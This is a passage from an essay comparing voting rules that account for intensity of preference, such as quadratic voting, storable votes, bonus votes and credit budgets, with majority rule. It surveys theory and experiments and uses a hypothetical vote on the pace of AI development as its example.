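| What people are unsure about | Inefficiency of quadratic voting | Inefficiency of majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| The centre of a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution of stakes | Up to 2.2% | 0% |
| The share who support each side, with every share equally likely | Up to 3% | Up to 25% |
| Support in the California referendum, give or take 5 percentage points | 4% | 47% |
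| Support in the California referendum, give or take 20 percentage points | 1.2% | 7% |

Majority rule does better in the first row because the stakes meet Bowen's symmetry condition. Quadratic voting responds to differences in intensity that don't affect which outcome is efficient, and it also suffers from the underdog effect. Majority rule can also do better in cases like the second row if one side usually has more supporters and people on both sides care about the same amount on average.

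The California rows show the opposite situation. In Weyl's model, Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, gets an expected 52% of the vote. He assumed that 4% of voters would pay an average of $34,000 each to defeat it, and that the other 96% would pay an average of $5,000 each to get their way, whichever side they were on. Under these assumptions, the ban would be efficient only if more than 64% of the larger group supported it. Majority rule would usually pass the ban anyway, which gives majority rule an inefficiency of 47%, nearly as bad as a coin toss.

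These results depend heavily on the assumed dollar amounts, which are rough estimates, not measurements of what voters would pay. The comparison could apply to AI if a small group had about seven times as much at stake as everyone else and mostly took one side. The group might be patients hoping for faster medical research or workers hoping to delay the automation of their trade. If large stakes were equally common on both sides, the case for quadratic voting over a simple majority would be much weaker.

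### Mistakes and expressive voting

Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, object that the main papers on quadratic voting mostly assume full turnout and extremely rational voters. Standard theory already has trouble explaining why millions of people vote in ordinary elections, where each vote has almost no chance of changing the result. Very few people would carefully work out how to buy one two-thousandth of a vote.

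Weyl studied two possible explanations. One is that people overestimate the chance that their vote will matter, particularly when that chance is tiny. The other is that they enjoy expressing their preferences and will pay something just to do so. Both make people buy more votes than the theory predicts, and he cites early experiments suggesting that they do.

When one side has more at stake, this extra buying widens the winning margin and makes it more expensive for an extremist to overturn the result. In Weyl's fat-tailed example, inefficiency falls with the square of the number of voters if people vote partly to express themselves, but only with the square root if they are purely calculating.

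When the stakes balance, the same behaviour does some harm because people differ in how much they overestimate their influence or enjoy expressing themselves. These differences add random noise to the vote. In a large balanced electorate, Weyl's formulas imply that expected inefficiency is

½ × (1 − the correlation between people's votes and their stakes).

The formula applies to both rules. If stakes follow a bell curve, the correlation under majority rule is about 0.8, which gives an inefficiency of 10%. Quadratic voting can be modeled with noise by multiplying the number of votes each person buys by a random factor with an average of 1. If the factor's standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation is 0.89 and the inefficiency is about 5%. If the standard deviation is 1, the inefficiency is nearly 15%. Majority rule does better once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.76.

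When stakes are more unequal, majority rule discards more information and quadratic voting can tolerate more noise. In a balanced, fat-tailed version of the California model, majority rule's inefficiency is about 43%.

All of this assumes that people's mistakes and expressive motives are unrelated to which side they are on and how much they have at stake. Weyl thought a systematic connection was not particularly realistic, but Kaplow and Kominers point out that the reasons that lead some people to turn out may also affect how they vote. If campaigners on one side of the AI question had persuaded supporters that every vote was vital, those supporters would buy more votes for the same stake. Adding more voters would not remove that bias.

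### Rival mechanisms

Economists already had rules that pick the efficient outcome in theory, some of which also work perfectly in small groups. The best known is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalizes Edward Clarke's 1971 proposal to charge only people whose announced stakes change the result. Under this rule, nobody has to estimate their chance of changing the result or know how stakes are distributed.

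Its main weakness is that two people can defeat it. In the example with a million voters, B is ahead by $60 million. If two A supporters each announce a stake of $100 million, A wins. Neither pays anything, because neither changed the result alone. A would still have won if only one of them had announced nothing. One person with two identities could do the same.

The mechanism also has practical problems. The organisers cannot return the money they collect to the voters, and Weyl notes that this loss can exceed the gain over majority rule. People may also have to set aside cash equal to their entire announced stake. Otherwise, someone could announce an enormous stake and declare bankruptcy in the unlikely event of having to pay. Under quadratic voting, by contrast, people pay small amounts that they know in advance.

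To set charges under the expected-externality mechanism, the 1979 scheme that charges people for expected harm, the organisers have to know the distribution of stakes. Two people can still cheat when one side is clearly ahead. If B leads by $60 million and two A supporters each announce $40 million, together they overturn the result. Each pays almost nothing, because neither announcement alone would be expected to overcome B's lead, so the expected harm is almost zero.

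Quadratic voting trades perfect efficiency in small groups for some protection against this kind of manipulation, since every vote costs money whether or not it changes the result. Voters can still gain by coordinating their purchases, and how many must take part depends on how stakes are distributed and whether other voters expect the coordination.

If the organisers knew the average stakes on each side, they would not need any of these mechanisms. In the original example, where B supporters care three times as much as A supporters, an ordinary ballot would pick the efficient outcome if B needed only 25% of the vote to win. John Ledyard and Thomas Palfrey showed that an adjusted threshold of this kind works in large populations. But someone would have to decide how much more B supporters care, which is the difficulty Dahl raised. In a dispute about AI, each side would have reason to contest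 the figure.

It is also hard to use stated intensity without charging for it, because people can exaggerate freely. According to *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025), under any two-option rule that makes people report truthfully, stated intensity cannot change the average chance of reform. But it can still affect when reform happens, and the paper gives an example where a rule that uses intensity produces more total value than any majority or supermajority threshold.

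### Turnout as a signal of intensity

Ordinary elections may already work something like quadratic voting, because voting takes time and effort, and people who care more will put up with more inconvenience. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) shows that when voting is voluntary and takes effort, a large election under majority rule can pick the efficient outcome almost every time.

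In this model, people vote if voting costs them less than their stake multiplied by the chance that one vote changes the result. Suppose that chance is 1% and the cost of voting is spread evenly across people from $0 to $20. Someone with $100 at stake votes if it costs less than $1, and someone with $300 at stake votes if it costs less than $3, so turnout is 5% in the first group and 15% in the second. In the original example of sixty A supporters and forty B supporters, A would get three votes on average and B would get six.

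As in quadratic voting, doubling a group's votes quadruples its total cost. Among 1,000 people with these costs, the 50 who find voting easiest spend $25 worth of effort in total, while the 100 who find it easiest spend $100 worth. Unlike a quadratic payment, this effort isn't returned to anyone.

A vote for the side that is behind is slightly more likely to matter, so its supporters have an extra reason to vote. Krishna and Morgan proved that this extra turnout can narrow the gap but cannot reverse the result. Even a minority of 10% would win if its members cared more than nine times as much as the other 90%.

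Supermajority rules are an exception. If A needs two-thirds of the votes, B supporters' stakes count four times as much as A supporters' stakes in a large election. A needs twice as many votes as B, and each B vote is also about twice as likely to be decisive, so more B supporters vote. A two-thirds requirement for changing AI policy would therefore protect the existing policy, whether fast or slow, much more strongly than the vote threshold alone would suggest.

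The theory behind relying on turnout requires turnout to shrink toward zero as the electorate grows. In a national election where one vote had a one in ten million chance of mattering, a person with $300 at stake would accept inconvenience worth only three-thousandths of a cent to vote. Actual turnout is far higher, so many people must be voting out of duty, habit or enjoyment. Their votes count equally however much they care about the result, and can easily outnumber those of people who turned out because of the stakes.

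The result is also less general than the early draft suggested. In the published article, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allowed for much more uncertainty about the size of the electorate. They found that majority rule is sure to pick the efficient outcome only under certain conditions on the distributions, and gave examples where it fails without them. Governments also cannot simply adjust the inconvenience of voting to secure the efficient outcome. In the model of *No Midcost Democracy* (2025), some partisans always vote, while everyone else votes only if it seems worthwhile. Making voting less convenient can make a given option more likely to win over one range of inconvenience and less likely over another.

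Turnout can also signal how important an issue is to the public as a whole. In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose inviting a random panel of citizens to vote on a question that parliament also considers. The number who vote determines whether the panel's majority or parliament has the final say. In their model, people are more willing to study an issue that affects them strongly, and informed people are more likely to vote, so high turnout suggests that the panel's judgement is reliable.

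If parliament has little bias, the best rule is to let citizens decide when turnout is above a threshold and parliament decide when it is below. If parliament is so biased that it ignores its own information, citizens should always decide. With moderate bias, the best rule may switch back and forth between citizens and parliament as turnout rises, because parliament also makes better decisions on important issues.

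The model assumes that citizens share the same goal and differ only in how strongly the issue affects them and what they know about it. Cloud voting might therefore suit a technical question, such as which safety test would work best. If people want different speeds of AI development because they would gain or lose different things, high turnout would show that many of them care, but not which side cares more.

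## Storable votes and budgets of voting credits

Voters can also gain influence over one decision by giving up influence over another, instead of paying money. Usually, each voter gets the same budget of votes or credits to spread over several decisions.

Such a budget reveals nothing about intensity if people can spend it on only one choice between two options. Suppose 100 people each receive 25 credits for a vote between AI policies A and B, and the credits are worthless afterwards. Nobody has a reason to save credits, so everyone spends all 25 on five votes, and someone who hardly cares has the same influence as someone whose livelihood is at stake. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, A wins by 300 votes to 200, the same result as under majority rule. Voters need to give up something they value when they spend credits on AI, so the vote on AI must share a budget with other issues they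 care about.

### Storing votes between meetings

In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed a rule for committees that meet regularly, such as the council that sets interest rates at the European Central Bank. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can either cast it or save it. Someone who abstains at the first meeting can cast up to two votes at the second, but nobody can borrow votes from future meetings. The side that casts more votes wins each decision.

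In the simplest case, two members make two decisions. At the first meeting, they know how much they care about the first decision but not how much they will care about the second. Casella showed that each member should cast the vote if they care about the first decision at least as much as they care about decisions on average, and save it otherwise.

Suppose stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, so the threshold is $50. Under ordinary voting with a coin toss for ties, each member gets their way three-quarters of the time. With storable votes, a member gets their way at the first meeting seven-eighths of the time if they have more than $50 at stake, and five-eighths of the time if they have less. The average is still three-quarters, but members win more often when they have more at stake. Over the two meetings, the gain over deciding everything by coin toss is one-eighth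 larger with storable votes than with ordinary voting.

Casella proved that storable votes produce a gain in two-member committees over any number of meetings. She found counterexamples in larger committees, but her analysis suggests there will usually be a gain if the committee is large enough, preferences are not too polarised or the series of meetings is long enough.

### Minorities that lose every vote

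Storable votes can also help a group that is outnumbered on every issue. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give an example with 100 citizens and three proposals. The 55 members of group A want all three to pass, and the 45 members of group B want all three to fail. The table shows how much each person has at stake.

| Issue | Stake of each A member | Stake of each B member | Total for A | Total for B | Efficient winner |
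|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 | B |

Suppose issue 3 is a proposal to speed up or slow down AI development. Under majority rule, A wins all three votes and would keep winning however many issues there were, so the B members' votes never affect an outcome.

Now suppose everyone has one ordinary vote on each issue and one extra vote to use on any of them. If people use the extra vote where they have the most at stake, A wins issue 1 by 110 to 45 and issue 2 by 55 to 45, while B wins issue 3 by 90 to 55. All three outcomes are efficient, and their total value is 410 instead of 330.

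If A's members knew what B was planning, they could do better by moving 36 of their extra votes to issue 3. They would win it by 91 to 90 and still win issue 1 by 74 to 45. B could respond by moving its extra votes to issue 2, which it would then win by 90 to 55. To guarantee a win on all three issues, A would need 36 extra votes on each, or 108 in all, but it has only 55.

In the model that Casella and colleagues analyse, each group knows which side the other is on but not how much it cares about each issue. The majority has more votes in total, so it can usually win on the issues that matter most to it. The minority therefore tends to win on issues that matter a lot to it and little to the majority.

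### One bonus vote in a large election

In *A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda*, Casella and Gelman (2008) adapted storable votes to ballots with several unrelated questions. Each voter gets one regular vote on each question and a single bonus vote to add to any of them. The organisers decide how many regular votes the bonus vote is worth. If the questions are similar in how strongly people tend to feel about them, voters do best to use the bonus vote where they have the most at stake.

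Giving people several bonus votes may have no advantage over giving them a single, heavier one. In a large electorate, using one bonus vote barely changes the chance that the next will matter, so if AI is the best place for a person's first bonus vote, it is usually the best place for the second. In several cases that Casella and Gelman examined, voters put all their bonus votes on one question.

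The bonus vote gives people more influence over their top priority, but other people's bonus votes reduce their influence over everything else. There is a gain only if the top priority matters sufficiently more than the average question. When the electorate is evenly split on every question and stakes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a bonus vote improves on majority rule if it is worth less than

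2(*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1)

regular votes, where *k* is the number of questions. The limit is six regular votes for two questions and three for five, and it never falls below two. The best weight in this case is one. If people feel strongly about most of the questions, their top priority stands out less and the bonus vote should be lighter.

The gain is small when neither side tends to have stronger preferences. With three questions and a bonus vote worth one regular vote, the improvement over tossing coins is 6% greater than under majority rule, and the value per person shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. But a bonus vote of any weight produces a gain on average if nobody knows beforehand how many people will support each proposal and minorities do not tend to care less than majorities.

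Bonus votes are most useful when the electorate is evenly split but one side has more at stake. Majority rule is then no better than a coin toss, however many people vote. With bonus votes, the side that uses more of them is almost certain to win a large election. The result moves from the median towards the mean if the side with more at stake also uses more bonus votes. Casella and Gelman proved that this side will use more if strong preferences are more common on it at every level of intensity. The exceptions they found were not easy to construct.

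A vote on AI could be one of the exceptions. Suppose fifty people favour policy A, and each has $200 at stake in it and $300 at stake in another question. Another fifty favour policy B, but only twenty of them care much about it. Each of those twenty has $400 at stake in B and less in the other question. A is the efficient outcome, since it is worth $10,000 to its supporters while B is worth about $8,000. But A's supporters use their bonus votes on the other question, and the twenty who care most about B use theirs on AI, so B wins by 70 votes to 50.

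The bonus vote also limits how large a majority can lose. If the bonus is worth one regular vote, a minority can at most double its votes, so a group with less than a third of the voters cannot win however much its members care. In the 64 to 35 vote based on the AP-NORC poll, the smaller side could win only if at least 30 of its members used their bonus votes on AI and almost nobody on the larger side did.

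Small committees need stronger differences in intensity, at least if they have an odd number of members and so avoid ties under majority rule. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) gives a sufficient condition for some weight of the bonus vote to produce a gain. With five members and three proposals, the condition holds if a member's largest stake is on average more than 29% above their average stake. Evenly spread stakes meet it, since the largest is then on average 50% above the average stake. With an even number of members, some weight always produces a gain.

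### Credits with a quadratic price

A single bonus vote shows which issue matters most to a voter but not by how much. The credit version of quadratic voting lets people express finer differences because each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, trace the idea of using this version for several referendums to Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who wanted to keep real money out of political votes.

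Suppose a voter has *C* credits and stakes of *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on in the issues on the ballot. The voter believes that every extra vote, on any issue, raises the chance of winning that issue by *p*. The voter chooses numbers of votes *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on to maximise

*p*(*x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂ + …), subject to *v*₁² + *v*₂² + … = *C*.

At the best choice, the last credit spent must be worth the same on every issue, or the voter would gain by moving it. On issue *j*, a little more of a vote is worth *px*ⱼ and costs 2*v*ⱼ credits at the margin, so *px*ⱼ/2*v*ⱼ has to be equal across issues. Votes are therefore proportional to stakes, and the budget determines the scale:

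*v*ⱼ = √*C* × *x*ⱼ / √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + …).

The last square root is the length of the voter's list of stakes, calculated as in Pythagoras's theorem. Someone with 25 credits, $3 at stake in AI and $4 at stake in housing has a list of length 5, and so casts three votes on AI and four on housing, using 9 + 16 credits. Multiplying each stake by the number of votes cast on that issue and adding the results gives 25. Putting all the credits into housing would give five votes and a total of only 20, and splitting them equally would give a total of about 24.7. If each vote took one credit instead, the voter would do best to put all 25 on housing.

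Unlike the money version, this one doesn't require voters to agree about how much a vote matters, because *p* cancels out. But each voter does have to believe that a vote matters equally on every issue. If the voter in the example thought a vote was twice as likely to matter on AI as on housing, the $3 stake would count as $6, and the voter would cast about 4.2 votes on AI and 2.8 on housing.

Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, present this derivation but point out that nobody had rigorously analysed how people would vote in equilibrium across several issues. The chance of changing a result varies with the number of votes cast, but they suggest that the rule might still work well if voters overlook this.

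Georgescu and colleagues formalised a version for one decision with more than two options, in which voters spread their credits over the options and can vote for or against each. A ballot with three possible speeds for AI could therefore show something about how strongly voters feel, even if it covered no other issue. A voter who finds two of the speeds acceptable and dreads the third could spend most of their credits against the third. However, a voter can sometimes gain by insincerely supporting another option more strongly than their favourite.

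### Relative and absolute intensity

If the voter had $30 and $40 at stake instead of $3 and $4, the length of the list would also be ten times as great, so the votes would still be three and four. The table shows how people with different stakes would spend 25 credits.

| Stake in AI | Stake in housing | Votes on AI | Votes on housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | 3 | 4 |
| $30 | $40 | 3 | 4 |
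| $4,000 | $4,000 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| $4 | $0 | 5 | 0 |

The person with $4,000 at stake in AI casts fewer votes on it than the person with $4 at stake, who has nothing else to spend credits on. Votes reflect only how strongly a person feels about AI relative to the other issues on the ballot. Someone desperate for a cure that faster AI could bring, or desperate to prevent a disaster it could cause, gets no extra weight on AI if everything else on the ballot is just as important to them. On a ballot with ten issues, they would cast about 1.6 votes on each, the same as someone with a mild and equal interest in all ten.

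People who care about only one issue have the most influence over it. With 25 credits, they cast five votes on it, about 3.2 times as many as someone who cares equally about ten issues. If 25 people cared only about AI and 75 cared equally about all ten issues, the 25 would outvote the 75 on AI by 125 votes to 119. The fixed budget prevents anyone from acting as an extremist in the sense used earlier, since nobody can cast more than five votes on AI.

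The credit version picks the efficient outcome on every issue if all voters' lists of stakes have the same length. Casella and Macé suggest putting many issues on the ballot to make the lengths more alike. This should work if people just care about different things, because large and small stakes then average out, but it won't help if some people care more about everything. Another option is to change the standard of efficiency and measure total value only after scaling everyone's stakes to the same length. The credit version is then efficient by definition (given the assumption about *p*), and people who think everyone's concerns should have equal weight overall may prefer this standard.

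A better-designed ballot would not remove the limit. In *Qualitative Voting*, Hortala-Vallve (2007) compares a voter who cares a great deal about each of two issues with one who cares equally little about both. Both want the best combined chance of winning the two votes, so if declaring strong feelings on both issues improved that chance, the second voter would declare them too. Hortala-Vallve proved that any rule without payments must therefore give these two voters the same influence if it treats the two issues alike and gives people no reason to lie.

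### What linking decisions can achieve

Linking decisions can produce gains even without absolute intensity. Hortala-Vallve's own rule, qualitative voting, gives everyone a fixed number of votes to distribute freely and simultaneously over a known list of issues. In his example, two friends, Anna and John, disagree about both a restaurant and a film. If they vote on each question separately, both votes tie. Anna cares more about the restaurant and John about the film, so under qualitative voting each puts all their votes on the question they care more about and wins it.

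For two voters and two issues, with each stake equally likely to be high or low, Hortala-Vallve proved that no rule that gives voters a reason to be truthful does better on average than qualitative voting. The same is true for three voters if their stakes in the two issues differ enough, but three voters can also settle into splitting their votes evenly, which reproduces majority rule. If a coin toss rather than an ordinary majority vote settles ties, majority rule does better than qualitative voting.

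*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proves that the loss caused by people's incentive to exaggerate almost disappears when a mechanism links enough similar decisions. In its voting example, two people choose between two options. Each person prefers one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. If asked how strongly they feel about a single decision, both will say 2. The best workable rule is to hold a vote and toss a coin if they disagree, which achieves six-sevenths of the possible improvement over always tossing a coin.

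Now suppose that they face 100 such decisions. Each person must report a stake of 2 for the first option exactly 25 times, a stake of 1 for it 25 times, and the same for the second option. The organisers then decide every case as if the reports were true. Someone who reports a 2 when the true stake is 1 has one fewer 2 to report where it is needed, so people do best to be as truthful as their quotas allow. They have to misreport only when their stakes don't match the quotas, for instance when someone has 28 stakes of 2 for the first option. The share of forced misreports falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions cut it to a tenth.

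Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the original article in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, but the theorem still holds. The theorem describes a limit that no real ballot reaches. Hortala-Vallve shows in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* that full efficiency is never possible with a finite number of decisions.

The theorem is still subject to the limit on absolute intensity, because the organisers must know how each person's stakes are distributed before they can set the quotas. They can allow for one person's stakes being ten times as large as another's only if they already know this. Dahl's objection that outsiders cannot observe how strongly people feel applies here too.

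Casella and Gelman calculated how this approach compares with a single bonus vote when stakes are spread evenly and the electorate is evenly split. In that case, the quotas amount to asking voters to rank the questions, with each step up the ranking adding one vote. The table shows how much each method adds to majority rule's improvement over deciding by coin toss.

| Number of questions | Gain from one bonus vote | Gain from ranking all the questions |
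|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |
| Very many | About 0% | 15% |

With a handful of questions, one bonus vote therefore achieves a good part of what the more complicated rule does. The theorem also requires stakes to be independent across people and decisions, and every decision to be of the same general kind. A long series of decisions about whether to license particular AI systems might come close to meeting these conditions, but a single vote on the overall speed of AI would not, because far more would be at stake in it than in anything else on the ballot.

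### Who chooses the rest of the ballot

When issues share a budget, the result on AI depends on what else people are voting on. In the original example, sixty A supporters each have $100 at stake in AI policy and forty B supporters each have $300, so B is the efficient outcome. Suppose everyone has 25 credits to spend on AI and one other issue.

| Other issue | Stake of each A supporter | Stake of each B supporter | Votes for A on AI | Votes for B on AI | AI policy chosen |
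|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | $300 | $100 | 95 | 190 | B |
| Housing | $100 | $300 | 212 | 141 | A |
| Pensions | $0 | $900 | 300 | 63 | A |

Each voter's view of AI is the same in every row. When parks are also on the ballot, everyone's list of stakes has the same length, and B wins by two to one, which matches the ratio of the total stakes. When pensions are on the ballot instead, B's supporters spend most of their credits on pensions, and B gets a smaller share of the votes on AI than it would under majority rule.

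An organiser who wanted A to win would therefore pair AI with an issue that B's supporters care about even more. Either side could use this tactic, whether A stands for faster or slower development. It works only if voters think the outcome of the other issue is uncertain, since they would otherwise have no reason to spend votes on it.

A heated issue also draws bonus votes away from AI, though this partly corrects itself. As more bonus votes go to the heated issue, each one is less likely to change the result, so people who care almost as much about another issue use theirs on that instead. In one of Casella and Gelman's two-question examples, the second question attracts 59% of the bonus votes when its average stakes are a third higher than the first's, and 66% when they are 60% higher.

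Organisers could also split AI policy into several questions, such as a licensing rule and a limit on computing power. Casella and Gelman's main results assume that a voter's stake in one question doesn't depend on the outcome of another. This assumption fails if a strict limit on computing power would make licensing pointless. People then have preferences over combinations of policies (four for two yes-or-no questions, eight for three), and separate votes may not lead to a combination they want.

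When votes are held in sequence, their order may also matter. In Casella's example with two members and two meetings, someone who uses a vote at the first meeting may face an opponent with two votes at the second. An organiser who knew what one member cared about could schedule that issue first and the AI decision second. If the member used their vote on the first issue and the opponent saved theirs, the opponent would decide AI policy alone. A member who expected this could save their vote for the AI decision.

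Casella's 2011 article studies a committee chair who chooses the order of a known list of proposals when everyone has one bonus vote. The other members know that the chair may want them to use up their bonus votes before a favourite proposal comes up, so they can draw conclusions from the order. In some equilibria they can infer where the chair will not use the bonus vote. They then avoid competing with the chair on the remaining proposals, so the chair wins more often on the issues the chair cares about most. The effect on the other members can be good or bad, but the effects were very small in all the cases Casella calculated. This chair can only reorder proposals that everyone already knows about, which is a much weaker power than choosing what else goes on the ballot.

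## What happened when people used these ballots

In the theory, voters compare the price of each extra vote with its chance of changing the result. Real voters rarely make this calculation, so researchers have tested whether these ballots still work when people go by instinct. The best evidence comes from laboratory and survey experiments, because the few real decisions made with these ballots had no good comparison with ordinary voting. Casella and Macé reviewed rules that let people shift votes between decisions and concluded that a modest but reliable improvement over majority rule is a realistic goal.

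The main experiments score voting rules on similar scales. A rule scores 0% if it does no better than tossing a coin when people disagree, and 100% if it always picks the efficient outcome.

### Storable votes in the laboratory

For *An experimental study of storable votes* (2006), Casella, Gelman and Palfrey recruited 182 students at two Californian universities for their main sessions. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote for each proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals, to use at any point. Before each vote, a computer gave every student a random stake of up to 100 for or against the proposal. Students earned their stake if their side won and nothing if it lost. After the last proposal, they joined new groups and started again, usually for 30 rounds.

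The best strategy is hard to work out, because a student has to compare what a bonus vote would achieve now with what it might achieve later. In the simplest case, with two students and two proposals, a student should in theory use both bonus votes on the first proposal if their stake is above 50 and save both otherwise. Students often split them instead. Most commonly, they cast one vote when their stake was low, two when it was middling and three when it was high, though the stakes at which they switched varied from student to student.

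Their payoffs still came close to the predictions, which accounted for 97.5% of the variation between sessions. Almost all the students cast more votes when they had more at stake, though they occasionally slipped. Casella and colleagues had proved that, for groups of two, any such strategy improves on ordinary voting. Splitting the bonus votes can even raise the expected score, from 37% when each student follows the best selfish strategy to 44% when both cast two votes for stakes between 33 and 66.

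The table shows the scores that the theory predicts for each group size.

| Group size | Ordinary voting | Storable votes, two proposals | Storable votes, three proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 37% | 53% |
| 3 | 86% | 80–86% | 81% |
| 6 | 81% | 87% | 86% |

In the experiment, storable votes produced an average gain over ordinary voting of 38% in groups of two and 4% in groups of six, but groups of three did 3% worse. Two people who disagree always tie under ordinary voting, so almost any information about intensity helps. Majority rule already does well in groups of three because they never tie, and storable votes can let a member who has saved enough votes overrule the other two on the last proposal without caring more about it than they do.

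The groups were very small and neither side tended to have more at stake, so the experiment did not test the case where storable votes should help most.

### Buying votes at a quadratic price

Goeree and Zhang tested the money version on 250 students in Zürich, in ten groups of three and twenty groups of eleven. In each period, a computer gave every student a preferred option and a stake, which was 10 three-quarters of the time and 70 otherwise. Students gained their stake if their option won and lost it otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, they could buy up to ten votes, and each received an equal share of what the rest of the group paid. The groups used both quadratic and majority voting for 20 periods, then chose by majority vote which one to use for another 20.

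Eighteen of the 20 groups of eleven students (90%) chose the quadratic rule, though only about 61% of the students in those groups voted for it. Just four of the ten groups of three chose it. Some students disliked that people could buy no votes and still collect a share of the payments, which is more obvious in a small group.

The next table covers the groups that chose the quadratic rule. Goeree and Zhang compared these groups' results with the score majority voting would have achieved if nobody had voted for the wrong option by mistake. They set two prices for the groups of eleven, one twice the other.

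| Groups | Majority voting, no mistakes | Quadratic voting, actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Three students, higher price | 79% | 93% |
| Eleven students, lower price | 71% | 85% |
| Eleven students, higher price | 71% | 89% |

By the inefficiency measure used earlier, quadratic voting roughly halved the loss at the lower price, from about 14.5% to 7.6%. The quadratic rule scored above 90% when the median and mean stakes favoured the same option, but between 43% and 55% when they favoured different options, so that majority voting would have picked the wrong one.

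One reason for the remaining errors is that students did not buy votes in proportion to their stakes. In groups of three, a student with 10 at stake should in theory buy one vote, and a student with 70 should buy five. On average, they bought 1.6 and 4.4. In groups of eleven at the lower price, students with low stakes again bought too many votes, and those with high stakes bought fewer than the recommended seven. High-stake students in these larger groups bought about the recommended number only at the higher price.

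Goeree and Zhang could explain much of this behaviour by assuming that students made random errors and overestimated their chance of changing the result. They also found that students seemed to think mainly about cost. At the higher price, students with low and high stakes spent about the same fraction of their stake on votes. Because the cost is quadratic, spending a fixed fraction buys votes in proportion to the square root of the stake. A stake seven times as large then buys about 2.6 times as many votes, close to the ratio of 2.7 in the groups of three.

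In theory, a cubic price would produce the same pattern. If voters in a referendum on AI behaved like these students, quadratic voting would understate the stakes of whichever side cared more, whether it wanted faster or slower development. It would still give intensity more weight than majority voting does. Goeree and Zhang calculated that the groups of eleven would have scored at least 96% if every student had bought the average number of votes for their stake. Most of the groups' losses therefore came from students with the same stake buying different numbers of votes.

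The gains were less widely shared than in Goeree and Zhang's theorem about large electorates. Students with low stakes did better than under majority voting in every version of the experiment. In groups of eleven, students with high stakes did no better at the lower price and worse at the higher one.

As in the experiment on storable votes, neither option tended to attract stronger preferences. The students also knew exactly how much they had at stake, because a computer showed them the amount. Someone voting on AI would first have to work out how much a faster or slower pace was worth to them.

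### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez studied preferences that people already had. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot:

- allowing bilingual classes in public schools;
- requiring state police to check the immigration status of people who commit an infraction, and to report undocumented immigrants;
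- making teachers work for five years instead of two before they could get tenure;
- requiring a public vote on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

Respondents said how they would vote on each of four propositions, then divided 100 points among the propositions according to how important each was to them. Half then received one bonus vote to add to any proposition. The other half used a simplified quadratic ballot, on which they chose one of four colours.

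| Colour | Number of votes | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Respondents could cast only one vote on each proposition, so anyone who chose red could not vote on the other three. As in the credit version of quadratic voting, concentrating on fewer issues reduced a person's total voting weight. To give the votes some consequence, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting each proposition that passed.

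On the quadratic ballot, 40% of respondents chose the single red vote, while fewer than 10% chose the four blue ones. According to the theory, people should choose red only if they care much more about one proposition than about any other. Judging by the points they had assigned, this was true of 24%.

Casella and Sanchez attribute the difference to a bias towards fewer, heavier votes. They estimated that respondents tended to choose red once their top proposition had about a third more points than the next, whereas respondents following the theory would have done so only once it had about 2.35 times as many. For example, someone who assigned 40, 30, 15 and 15 points would tend to choose red, although four blue votes would match those priorities better. Even the lower threshold failed to predict about half of the choices. If AI had been on this ballot, people who ranked it second would often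 have had no say on it, and those who ranked it first would have had too much.

Neither ballot changed any actual outcome. The immigration proposition came closest, failing on the quadratic ballot by 124.6 votes to 124.4. In the other half of the sample, its supporters had assigned more points to it than its opponents had, so it should have passed by that measure. It failed by 129 to 125 under majority voting, and it still failed with bonus votes, by 181 to 170, because opponents were more likely to use theirs on it. That difference may have been chance, since only 23 people ranked the proposition first but used their bonus vote elsewhere, 16 of them supporters.

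Because every ballot covered all four propositions, each half of the sample provided only one complete election. In *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, an earlier version of the study, Casella and Sanchez (2019) call these two data points "inadequate for any extrapolation". To see what might happen in similar electorates, they simulated 10,000 elections for each half. Each simulation drew the same number of voters at random from the original respondents, so some people appeared several times and others not at all.

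They also varied how people used their votes. In one version, the simulated voters made the same choices as the real respondents. In the others, they followed the theory, followed a statistical model of the respondents' behaviour, or chose partly at random. The table averages the results. (The combined rows leave out the respondents' actual choices, because nobody had used both ballots.)

| Source of voters | Ballot | Elections with a minority victory | Share of those elections that lowered total points | Average score | Majority voting's score |
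|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus-vote half | Bonus vote | 35% | 11% | 85% | 71% |
| Quadratic half | Quadratic | 30% | 31% | 98% | 94% |
| Both halves | Bonus vote | 18% | 14% | 94% | 89% |
| Both halves | Quadratic | 34% | 13% | 97% | 89% |

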